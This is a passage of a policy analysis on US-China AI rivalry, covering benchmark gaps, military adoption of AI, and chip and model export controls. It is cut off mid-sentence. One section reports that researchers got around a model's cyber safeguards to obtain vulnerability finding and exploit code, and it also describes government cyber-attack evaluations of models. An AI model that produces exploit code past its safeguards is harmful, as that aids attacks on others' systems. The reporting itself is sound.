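On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. A lag of eight months therefore makes a large difference on hard tasks, even if both models do almost equally well on easy ones.

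The gap between the two countries appears to have narrowed until the summer of 2026 and widened since. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, only two American models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed.

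Government tests soon showed a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in browser software, the American models were able to run their own code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

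By December the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index, up from four in January, according to Huxiu. Part of the increase came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

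By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at a record low of about 3 percent. Small percentage gaps can mislead when scores are near the maximum. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, so it made two and a half times as many mistakes as the model that scored 96 percent. The December figures are newer and rely more on unpublished questions, so the gap was probably growing at the end of 2026, though a few months of data are not enough to tell whether that will last.

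Months can also hide a growing gap, because the difference in capability depends on how fast the frontier moves:

gap in points = points gained per month × lag in months

The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points. If the frontier rose twice as fast, the same lag would amount to about 16 points.

### Many followers or a single leader

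Frontier AI can be called bipolar only if the lag behind the United States is short enough for China to count as a frontier power but long enough to exclude third countries. Both conditions are open to challenge because the lag is only a matter of months.

However, the lag may matter too little to set the leaders apart. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the advantage of the best models over open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, any country with a modest cluster of chips can come close to the frontier by downloading a model. Kimi K3, an open model, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four models, all closed, had done before. It could therefore attack small, poorly defended networks on its own.

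The main reply is that even a short lag matters in some contests, because only relative strength counts in them. A state that attacks with an older open model may face defenders who have already used a newer one to find and fix the same flaws. States that rely on open models also depend on companies that can stop publishing weights. And even when the lag is small, open models spread capability without creating new poles, because the ability to make the next model stays with the developer.

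The other challenge is that the American lead may compound until China drops out. Suppose China starts seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the American pace doubles. After a year, the United States has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and China has made 12, so the gap has grown from seven months to 19. Winter-Levy calls such an outcome "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the frontier premium is large. It depends on large gains from compute, a continued American lead in chips, and companies learning to block distillation and protect their methods.

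China might also speed up, however. If its developers gained the same speed-up at the same time, the gap would stay at seven months' worth of progress at the old pace. Anyone who still manages to distil American models also gets better answers as those models improve. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is another reason to be cautious about applying Anthropic's rate to the whole American side. The evidence from late 2026 makes a single leader plausible, but it covers too short a period to show that the lead is compounding.

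Scores on unpublished tests over the next several rounds of releases would help settle the matter. If the gap between American and Chinese models grew in both points and months, that would suggest a single leader. If the gap stopped growing and no third country trained a comparable model, the two-country pattern would hold. If a developer elsewhere matched the best Chinese models with its own training run, without distilling them, that would be evidence that production itself is spreading.

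Two other observations would show why the gap is changing. If Chinese models fell behind soon after American companies blocked distillation, that would suggest that much of China's position had depended on the output of American models. Assessments like METR's at other companies, including Chinese ones, would show whether AI speeds up research for everyone or mainly for the leader.

Public scores cover only the models that companies release. An American company could keep its best model for its own research, which would also prevent followers from training their models on its answers. The measured gap might then shrink while the real gap grew. METR saw performance data on unreleased models at Anthropic, but outside evaluators could miss the change if other companies don't give similar access.

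## How the United States and China turn AI into military capability

Chinese frontier models trailed American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. Military vetting can take longer than that. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing the company for top-secret work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A country can therefore lead in AI models while its armed forces use older models than its rival's forces do.

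With every term in months, the delays combine as follows:

American military lead = model lead + Chinese adoption time − American adoption time

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese forces need six months to put a new model into service and American forces need 18. A seven-month American lead in models then becomes a five-month deficit (7 + 6 − 18 = −5). If American forces need only one month, the lead grows to 12 months. A supplier's later models should arrive faster because the company has already been through its first clearance. The formula also covers only the age of the models, and a well-trained staff may get more out of an old model than a poorly trained staff gets out of a new one.

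### Where the time goes

A military first needs access to a model. American forces get it through contracts with private companies, which can set conditions. Chinese forces can download open-weight models and run them without anyone's permission. In November 2026, two US House committees described records of Chinese procurement requests for servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

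The next step is secure hosting. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the military has to install the model and enough chips to run it inside them. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to host a model on these networks for the Pentagon, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said the Pentagon could not simply "turn on a few other models" when relations with Anthropic broke down. China's difficulty at this step is hardware. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found Chinese military buyers seeking advanced U.S.-designed chips.

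Engineers then have to connect the software to sensors and weapons. Before Maven, staff moved target detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In 2024 US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. The Pentagon still loses time connecting its systems. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised restrictive data rules and duplicated work between the services. It also found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to link all American forces.

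Testing has to cover conditions that an enemy creates on purpose, such as jamming, decoys and false data. Training teaches staff when to distrust an AI system's output, and doctrine, the military's agreed way of fighting, determines what they do with it. American forces have recent wars to learn from. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own officers call the complacency that can follow "peace disease". Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) used the phrase as the title of their study of whether the Chinese military is ready for battle. Exercises can replace some of this experience, but their designers choose which surprises to include.

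### Two theories of adoption

Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory in the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. It compares innovations by how much money they take and how much they force an organisation to change. Horowitz judged an organisation's capacity for change by how much it experiments, how broadly it defines its task and how old it is, since older organisations have more people with a stake in existing methods. Expensive innovations that require little change favour rich, established powers, while cheap ones that require a lot of change favour newcomers.

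Besides the aircraft carrier, Horowitz's evidence included suicide bombing. It costs very little, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while younger ones such as Hamas did. Factors other than age could explain this difference. The IRA, for example, might have lost its supporters by using suicide attacks, however young it was. Organisational capacity is also easier to recognise after an army has succeeded or failed than before, and war can change an organisation quickly, as it did in Ukraine.

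The theory makes different predictions for different layers of military AI. General models are extremely expensive to develop, but a staff officer can use one to summarise reports without any change to the chain of command. Attack drones are cheap, but using them requires new units, new career paths and a willingness to treat aircraft as expendable. The United States should therefore find general models easier to adopt than attack drones.

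In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers made this possible. Japan later led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

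Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. Electricity's military effects were broad but took decades to appear and depended on a strong civilian industry. By this reasoning, the number of engineers who can adapt AI to routine tasks such as maintenance and supply matters more than who has the best model this year. Ding has also found that China ranks much lower for spreading technology than for inventing it. That conflicts with Kahl's forecast that China's strength will lie in building AI into factories and infrastructure, unless China has since improved.

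Ding's theory explains growth over decades, but a war can be decided in weeks. The Soviet Union did poorly at spreading computers through its economy, yet it matched the United States in nuclear forces because it gave the military priority for resources. Unlike electricity, AI may also help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the code that connects a model to an old database, so a country with better models could also install them faster.

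### American orders to move faster

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out in its January 2026 AI strategy to shorten nearly every step in turning AI into military capability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion for buying them. A new board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Seven projects, in areas including drone swarms, battle-management agents, simulation and office work, had six months to produce a first demonstration.

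The 30-day clock starts at public release, so it does not cover models that companies keep for themselves. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers must meet this deadline alongside binding provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so the rule could reward popular software that contributes little to missions.

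In June, President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to buy from several suppliers, plan secure computing centres and build a test range for AI. Contracts must prevent any company from disabling or altering a system that troops depend on. The memorandum also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Many of these instructions depend on money from Congress.

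### AI in the war against Iran

The war against Iran is the best evidence of what AI American forces already use. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and planned the strikes with Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The trade publication DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, while humans made the final decisions on what to shoot.

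Use rose steeply during the war. At the peak, Pentagon users processed about 20 billion tokens a day, the fragments of text that language models read and write. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, assuming that the number kept doubling every six months, as its maker, Palantir, claims. Each user would then average about 250,000 tokens a day, as much as a heavy civilian user. Stanley worried most about whether the supply of computing power could keep up, so even the country with most of the world's computing power can run short of it on its military networks.

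These numbers show that the system is in large-scale use, but they are much weaker evidence of how far it improved the campaign. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven, but the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and the strength of the enemy's air defences. American-led forces hit thousands of targets in Iraq in 1991 without such software.

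Working faster also doesn't correct errors in the underlying data. On the first day of the war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that US officials told The New York Times an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Out-of-date intelligence was reportedly the cause. Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes in the long run. That depends on giving people enough time to check, which becomes harder as the number of targets grows.

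### The Pentagon against its supplier

The United States began this war using Claude, an AI model that its president had banned the day before. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, Claude's developer, to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

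At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply it without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. The attack on Iran began on February 28.

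The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight, and that a restricted model might stop working in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The facts in the California case weaken the Pentagon's argument about a sudden shutdown. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A contractual limit can still matter if it makes officers hesitate or exposes the government to a lawsuit.

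In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

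The dispute exposed a drawback of relying on private companies that can refuse the government. The damage is limited because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, which makes the military less dependent on any one supplier. Segal counts China's more stable relationship between state and industry as one of its advantages. Chinese companies could hardly refuse their government in public, which removes a source of delay but may also deprive commanders of warnings about what a model cannot do.

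### Paying for drones

American autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage than Maven. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative for the 2027 fiscal year (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Only $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion to software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion to institutions and staff. The request equals less than 6 percent of American military spending in 2025. A separate $2.3 billion request covers Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes.

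Hegseth also wants a one-time sum of about $50 billion to speed up production of autonomous and robotic systems. The money would come through a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command depends on the same kind of bill, whose passage is in doubt.

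The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It has an approved mission but no permanent commander, and its target date for a first working capability is October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress would have to authorise the command, although Hegseth can delegate some existing powers in the meantime. Creating a new organisation is a sensible response if Horowitz is right that established services resist disruptive weapons. It can also cause delays, because the services and the new command first have to settle who controls people and money.

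The Army has a more concrete plan, to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years. At roughly $2,900 each, many of them may have little AI on board. The Army expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Hegseth says the current stockpile of autonomous weapons is in the thousands and the goal is millions.

### What China is buying and testing

China's leaders use the term "intelligentisation" for their goal of using AI in military operations and command. It follows two earlier programmes, which gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) modern ships and aircraft and then linked them through data networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND study of Chinese military publications, describes intelligentisation as central to the aim of matching or surpassing American forces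 by mid-century.

China's main method is military-civil fusion, a set of policies that steer civilian technology and companies towards military needs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA uses it to draw on civilian AI. In Ding's terms, the state is trying to organise a flow of technology that a broad civilian industry might otherwise supply. Fusion gives the PLA access to strong companies, but it does not guarantee that a brigade can use what it receives.

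Procurement records give the most detailed public view of the results. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to tell companies what command, intelligence, cyber and targeting technology its units wanted to buy. According to The Decoder, the requests cover drone swarms, unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, deepfake tools and target detection on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also favours prototypes and short deadlines, so slow purchasing may be less of a problem for it than for the Pentagon.

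A request is evidence of what the PLA intends, but it does not establish that a company delivered the system, that it worked or that a unit trained with it. The sample may understate or overstate the PLA's capabilities, since the PLA can keep its most important programmes out of public tenders while minor units advertise projects that fail. The researchers also use the records to argue for tighter controls on American chips, as McFaul and Bresnick do directly in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. This policy view gives them a reason to stress the requests that involve American technology, though it does not change what the PLA asked for.

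The House committees' report describes the PLA using DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training, where the tasks included "intelligent penetration" of networks. The military has also explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and operate AI agents. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026, though the report does not disclose what they discussed. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that some Chinese researchers have instead used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train defence systems.

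China's drone programmes are harder to assess. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade could not show how much these machines do without human control, or whether a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, would stay coordinated under jamming. China's factories are a better reason than the parade to expect large numbers of drones. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment. This could be consistent with SIPRI's much lower figure for China's total budget, because equipment is only one part of a budget and money buys more of it at Chinese prices. The estimate covers all military equipment,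 most of which is not AI.

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, released in December 2025, is cautious about what China has achieved. It found that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025), but that finding covers civilian models and does not show how well the PLA uses them. The report also records widespread removals of generals and admirals, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). New commanders may be more open to new methods, but officers who fear dismissal are less likely to report that a favoured system has failed.

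### Are the two comparable?

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| General models | In service on classified networks and in combat | In use for cyber training; other uses under test |
| Command software | Maven in service across the forces | Requests and tests; extent of service unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | Thousands in stock, millions planned | On display in 2025; stock unknown |
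| Money for autonomy | $53.6 billion requested for 2027 | No published figure |
| Use in a major war | 38 days against Iran | None |
| Likely main delays | Clearance, data rules, disputes with suppliers | Advanced chips, realistic testing, combat experience |

The United States clearly leads in analysis and command software, because it has used such software in a large campaign and China has not. The comparison is much less certain for autonomous weapons. American plans for mass production are mostly still requests, while China has the larger industrial base and publishes almost nothing about its stocks. China could be stronger in a war that depended on replacing cheap drones every week.

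Secrecy may make the American lead look larger than it is. Pentagon officials publicise successes partly to win money from Congress, and PLA officers have no similar reason to do so. Maven worked during more than five weeks of American bombing of Iran, but Iran was a much weaker opponent than China would be. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of how Maven would work with satellites jammed, data links cut and headquarters under missile attack.

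The United States has used AI on a large scale in war. China has the models, money and factories to do the same, but there is no public proof that it has, so the evidence does not support treating the two as military AI powers of similar weight. China can still be a pole, because the United States already has to plan around it. But much of that planning responds to China's ships, missiles and industry, and would continue even if its military AI turned out to be poor. Evidence that PLA commanders from several services had used the same AI software in a realistic exercise, against an opponent free to jam and deceive it, would strengthen the case for China's military AI more than another parade or a higher benchmark score.

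## How control of chips and models creates dependence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was between a government and a domestic company. A foreign army that uses Anthropic's models depends on both the company and Washington, which can order the company to stop supplying it.

### Watching users and cutting them off

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* summarises their argument. Globalisation sent most cross-border activity through a few hubs, such as the large cloud companies and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut out particular users (the chokepoint effect). Neither effect gives the controller much power unless the hub has few substitutes.

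How much an AI supplier can see of its customers' activity depends on the product. A chipmaker can't see where its chips go after delivery, which makes smuggling easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. A foreign defence ministry that used such a service on ordinary terms would show an American company what its staff were working on. If the ministry ran the model on its own isolated network, the company would see nothing.

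### From lithography machines to models

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Its most important customer is Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest "foundry", or manufacturer of chips for designers such as Nvidia. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats ASML and TSMC as sources of national leverage. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

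Many of the finished chips go to cloud companies, and most of the largest are American. The EU gets about 70 percent of its cloud computing from suppliers outside the bloc (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home of the suppliers | When a cut-off starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | After months or years |
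| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | When customers need new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | When chipmakers run out of stock |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | At once |
| Closed models, hosted by the supplier | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | At once |
| Open-weight models | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | Only when users need a newer version |

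If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, at least until they needed parts or servicing from ASML. A provider can cut off access to a hosted model within an hour. The states at the top of the table therefore hold controls that take effect slowly, while the United States holds the ones that take effect quickly. The United States also has some control over the slower ones because ASML's machines contain American parts.

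### The June 2026 restrictions

The fastest way to exert control is to restrict access to a model, as shown by a dispute over Mythos, a series of Anthropic models that find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that in one government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. European institutions asked for access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate the model.

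Access seemed to be widening in early June. Anthropic announced that it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and it made the EU an offer after weeks of negotiation. On June 9 it released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks.

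The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older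 models available.

Anthropic argued that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some of the officials involved also came to think that the document behind the alarm was misleading, according to The New York Times. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese open-weight model could supply what the directive withheld in this case, though the directive also denied allies the two models' other capabilities.

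Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to advanced American models. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks.

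On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On the same day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request, had given the government the partners' names, and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Winter-Levy writes that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company.

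The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI's limits also ended later.

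Foreign users of Mythos had to wait longer than American ones. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its international Glasswing partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the programme's expansion to 150 more organisations then resumed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The model that allies wanted for finding security flaws in their own networks is therefore also an American weapon, which gives Washington a military reason to be selective about who has it.

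### Was it a kill switch?

Many European politicians called the directive a "kill switch", a means of turning off technology that another country depends on. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes this in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the government wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only legal tool that worked immediately. Export controls apply to foreigners, so an order under them has to single out foreigners. Other laws were less suitable, because emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, not withdraw them. American law also doesn't allow regulators to recall an AI model as they would a medicine.

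This account convincingly explains why the order took the form it did, but it explains the first two weeks better than what followed, because on June 26 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign ones did not. Even if nobody in Washington meant to hurt Europe, the US government had shown that it could withdraw the model worldwide in an evening without consulting its allies. Its motives still affect how often others should expect this to happen. A government that acts only on technical faults will lift its restrictions once a company fixes them, whereas one that wants concessions on trade or defence has a reason to keep them.

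The loss of Fable 5 probably did little immediate military harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, named hospitals, companies and researchers among those who lost it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew a wider lesson about defence, citing drones and counter-drone systems. These are a poor example, because Anthropic cannot withdraw tracking software that runs on board a drone. Cyber defence and staff planning are more exposed, since they benefit from the largest models and often rely on distant data centres.

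### Older controls on chips

The directive was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The older controls on chips get their reach largely from the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software or tools. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such tools.

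In 2020 Washington used this rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei designed its own phone processors but relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped. Three years later Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry whose manufacturing was still behind TSMC's. The cut-off seriously damaged Huawei and gave Chinese industry a strong reason to replace the missing supplier.

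Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip purchases by most of the world. It exempted eighteen close partners but covered some NATO members, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Six months later the directive on Fable 5 barred a Canadian in the United States from using an American model. Christakis cites a former US official, quoted in The New York Times, who called the combination "absurd".

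These reversals matter to anyone planning an army around American technology, because equipment programmes last for decades and the rules on access to chips changed direction twice in 2025.

### Pax Silica and China's draft rules

Washington also tries to hold the supply chain together through agreements. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition to secure semiconductor supplies and advanced manufacturing, with the stated aim of countering Chinese AI development. Nolan lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel among its members, and India joined in February 2026. The United States benefits because its partners become less likely to sell critical components to China. Members get a place in the American supply chain, but this did not secure their access to models in June. Washington rejected Britain's request for an exemption even though Britain was a member.

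China is preparing its own controls. On October 16, 2026, it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

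The Chinese draft would control the overseas deployment of restricted models but leave foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas the American directive stopped people from using the hosted service at all. Under the Chinese rules, a foreign army could find it easier to send its questions to a server in China than to install a restricted model on its own network, even though a security-conscious army would prefer to use its own network. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect Chinese models that armies have already downloaded. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so states that rely on future Chinese open models would need Beijing's continued consent, as many drone makers already do for Chinese components.

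### Can a chokepoint buy access?

If the United States can use its control of AI models as leverage, the Netherlands might do the same with chipmaking machines, or South Korea with memory chips. Winter-Levy makes this case for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and finds that controlling a supply chain chokepoint would help a middle power in nearly all of the scenarios considered. It would help most if American models pulled far ahead, because Washington would then have both the ability and the motive to ration access to them. The middle power need not make threats, since its importance to the supply chain may be enough to make Washington reluctant to cut it off.

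A chokepoint takes a long time to build. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, decades before they became a strategic asset in AI. Britain lost a possible chokepoint in 2014, when Google bought the AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss. Its paper recommends that governments concentrate on one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of critical companies, and trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

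Specialising in this way is one of four strategies in the Chatham House paper. A state can also align itself with one superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. The United Arab Emirates chose alignment and used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. This gave it access to advanced models, but it would lose a great deal if relations with the United States worsened. Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for its government. Hedging requires engineers who can make incompatible systems work together, and buying from both American and Chinese suppliers can make both sides suspicious, especially in defence.

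Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also proposes sharing. It argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that a group could preserve some freedom of choice by pooling what its members have and buying from one another. Mutual purchases would give a French or Canadian developer a larger market than its own government can offer. After the June cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This group has cloud customers and some model developers but, apart from ASML, controls few of the supply-chain stages that the leaders cannot do without. Adding Taiwan and South Korea would give it fabrication and memory.

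Taiwan and South Korea are also among the states least able to defy Washington, because both rely on American military support. The main weakness of the bargaining argument is that the leading state can answer a threat to one stage of the supply chain with pressure elsewhere, through tariffs, weapons sales or troop withdrawals. The Dutch government gave way over ASML's exports to China, although it held the industry's most famous chokepoint. A Dutch embargo would also hurt other middle powers first, because it would hit TSMC and Samsung directly, long before it affected an American model developer.

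China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show that a state can win concessions by restricting supplies that others need. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad new export restrictions on these metals. Within weeks it suspended the restrictions in a deal in which Washington suspended some of its own export controls and cut tariffs. But China could absorb American retaliation far better than a middle power could.

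Timing also favours the leader. The cost of a cut-off to each side can be written as

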